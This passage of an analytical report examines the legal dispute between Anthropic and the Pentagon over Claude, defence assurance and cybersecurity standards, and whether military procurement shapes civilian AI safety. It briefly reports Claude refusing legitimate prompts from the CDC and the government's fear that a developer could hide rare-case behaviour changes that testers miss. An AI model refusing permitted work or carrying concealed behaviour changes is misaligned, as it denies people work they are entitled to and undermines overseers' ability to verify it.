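In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't access a model once the military has it. The government still feared that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future version. This fear has some basis, because testers could miss a change that affected only rare situations. But any developer could make such a change, which seems a better reason to test every supplier's models than to exclude one supplier.

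The D.C. majority gave more weight to Anthropic's record. The company builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. In one case, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The case shows that a civilian safeguard can interfere with legitimate government work, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

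On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected it to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

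On 1 May, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude. He thought that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Pentagon for not expanding its capacity to evaluate models in line with the number of suppliers. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

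Each side's position has some support in older defence practice. Assurance applies only within a system's defined scope, and Anthropic was in effect saying that autonomous warfare lay outside Claude's. Under MIL-STD-882, however, a government official, not the supplier, accepts the remaining risk, but only after it has been analysed. An "any lawful use" clause stops the supplier from objecting, but it doesn't establish that the model performs well enough for a particular use. For example, a clinic could lawfully fly its medical drone at night even if nobody had tested it in the dark.

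### What could reach civilian products?

Security rules probably transfer most easily. The Pentagon began putting its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) into contracts in November 2025. CMMC checks whether a supplier protects sensitive government information. At the second of its three levels, a company must meet 110 NIST requirements, and for many contracts an outside assessor must confirm this. Like the Capability Maturity Model, CMMC rates the organisation and doesn't test the product. Purchases of only unmodified off-the-shelf products are exempt.

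Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon is to build its AI security rules on existing schemes such as CMMC where it can. To meet these rules, a laboratory might put stronger protection around a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the model's civilian and military versions shared a base model, this protection would also make the civilian version harder to steal or tamper with. That benefit is still a prediction. Anthropic's security clearance and its 2025 authorisation to handle sensitive unclassified data are documented, but they don't show that civilian users became any safer.

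Contract terms on testing are at an earlier stage. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in a client note, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), that agencies will turn the principles of NSPM-11, including assurance, into contract requirements. If the government also publishes its test methods, a hospital or bank could write them into its own contracts. So far, though, the standard clause that Hegseth ordered covers permission to use a model, not testing. GAO found that agencies seldom share lessons from their AI purchases, so useful clauses may also spread slowly.

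Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, has already been offered to civilian government. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced an agreement to supply it to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. The agreement doesn't show that those offices also received the military's looser usage policy. Trump's order of February 2026 then led many agencies to drop Claude.

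If a company makes a separate version for private customers, the safety practices it developed for the military may not reach them, as with the Orange Book's A1 systems. Having separate versions also lets a company loosen limits for the military while keeping them for the public.

Looser limits on military use are well documented. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions for the Pentagon, and Hegseth told the company that no other supplier had ever raised the concerns it did. On 27 February, as OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, Amodei reportedly told staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater". He was criticising a rival just after Anthropic had lost a customer, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. All these examples concern military use, and there is no good evidence yet that a company has loosened a civilian model's limits because of a defence contract.

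### Will the military pay for reliability?

Critics such as Khlaaf and West fear that lower military standards will become normal elsewhere. A developer that sees a large customer accept "imperfect alignment" may decide that less safety work is enough for all its customers. This is less likely because the Pentagon provides only a small share of AI companies' revenue, but the Pentagon can influence a company in ways other than buying its products.

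Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they took full effect. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. However, Anthropic gave this estimate while seeking protection in court, the California judge had blocked most of the measures since March, and the D.C. ruling concerns only defence work. Still, a supplier watching the case could reasonably conclude that the penalty for refusing the Pentagon might be far larger than the sale.

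The opposing argument is that soldiers need reliable tools more than most customers do. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators will stop using a model if nobody has worked out how it fails, so rushed testing defeats its own purpose. They also warn that staff will trust a model too much because it writes fluently and gives precise coordinates. Better evaluation would help with both problems. Trump's memorandum also makes research into reliability and robustness a priority, but only if Congress funds it.

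Military spending on reliability would probably benefit civilians more easily than looser usage limits would harm them. A company can apply a permissive usage policy only to its government version, but it would have little reason to withhold accuracy improvements in a shared base model from its other customers. The benefit depends on the military asking and paying for accuracy. In the January strategy, Hegseth made recent release and "model objectivity" primary criteria for buying a model, but set no maximum error rate.
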